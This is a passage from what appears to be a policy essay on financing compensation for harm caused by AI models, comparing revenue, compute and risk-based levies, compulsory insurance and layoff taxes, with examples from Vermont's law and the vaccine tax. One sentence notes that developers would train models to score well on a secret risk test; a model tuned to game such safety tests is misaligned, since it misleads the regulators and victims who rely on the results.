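A fund with a fixed total weakens this incentive even if it divides the bill by risk, so the total has to fall when harm falls. Suppose developer A's models cause $60 million of harm and B's cause $40 million, and the fund always collects $100 million. If A cuts its harm to $30 million, its share falls to 30/70 and it pays about $43 million instead of $60 million. A has prevented $30 million of harm but saved only $17 million, and B's bill has risen by $17 million although B's harm hasn't changed.

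Charging companies for past conduct cannot change that conduct. Supporters of Vermont's law have used this point to defend it, arguing in court that nothing in the law requires companies to change their behavior, Insurance Journal reports. That helps answer the objection that the state is regulating emissions, but it is also a reason not to expect the law to lead to cleaner fuel.

### What a risk-based levy would have to measure

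Online services could count their outputs from usage records. The chance that an output causes harm is much harder to measure. If that chance were one in a million, a test of a million typical prompts would find no harmful case 37% of the time. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take roughly 100 million prompts.

Testers could save effort by concentrating on risky requests, such as those for medical articles, and weighting the results by how often real users make them. But they would be counting dangerous answers rather than injuries, so someone would have to estimate how often a dangerous answer hurts anybody. Estimates of the average damage would have to come from studies like the comparison between Eastfield and its neighbor. Developers would also have a reason to train their models to do well on the test, so the prompts would have to stay secret and change often.

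Private insurers usually adjust premiums after claims, which spares them some of the testing needed to judge risk in advance. They can't do this when nobody can trace the harm, because they don't know which customer to charge more. They would have to judge each developer's risk by inspecting its safeguards, as nuclear insurers inspect plants.

### Choosing among the designs

The table compares the main options for AI. The three levies are assumed here to finance a fund that pays claims without proof of source.

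| Design | Who gets paid | Reward for a safer model | Main cost | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on revenue | Anyone the fund's rules cover | None | Falls on useful and harmful output alike | Pay nothing on free downloads |
| Levy on training compute | Anyone the fund's rules cover | None | Discourages large experiments, including safety research | Pay if they train within reach |
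| Levy based on risk | Anyone the fund's rules cover | Strong, if the tests track real harm | Constant testing and disputes over results | Testers can measure the model but not count private copies |
| Compulsory insurance alone | Victims who can prove their case | Some, if insurers inspect | Premiums, and insurers may refuse | Hard to insure, because they cannot recall copies |
| Tax on employers' layoffs | Dismissed workers | None | Makes firms more reluctant to hire | Reaches employers that run private copies |

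A levy on training compute comes closest to treating open-weight and closed developers equally, but it doesn't depend on how a model is used. The developer of a model that nobody downloads would owe as much as the developer of one used to write a million false articles, if both took the same compute to train. Charging the data centers that run models would follow use more closely and would cover open-weight models on rented machines, though not those on people's own computers. A state could also charge open-weight developers a fixed fee at release, but a fee that is small for a giant company might stop a university from releasing its model.

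The objection that levies tax useful work along with harm is strongest when the levy is meant to change behavior. Suppose the state charges one cent per output, the average damage in the earlier example. The charge would stop a student from asking a harmless practice question worth half a cent more than it costs, but it would not stop a scammer who expects to make $5 from a message. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest relying mainly on consumption taxes if AI displaces labor, which would spare businesses that use AI as an input.

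The objection matters less for a small levy meant only to pay victims. The vaccine tax also falls on a useful product, but at 75 cents it probably discourages few people from getting a shot.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether paying into a fund protects a developer from lawsuits. Vaccine makers got broad protection in return for the tax, because Congress feared they would leave the market. Vermont's law leaves every other remedy in place. Vermont's approach seems better for AI, since a flat levy plus immunity would leave developers with little financial reason to be careful. The fund could pay quickly and then sue any wrongdoer who was later identified. In Eastfield, it could try to recover its $1.8 million from the water filter company if that company's orders were later found in the logs.
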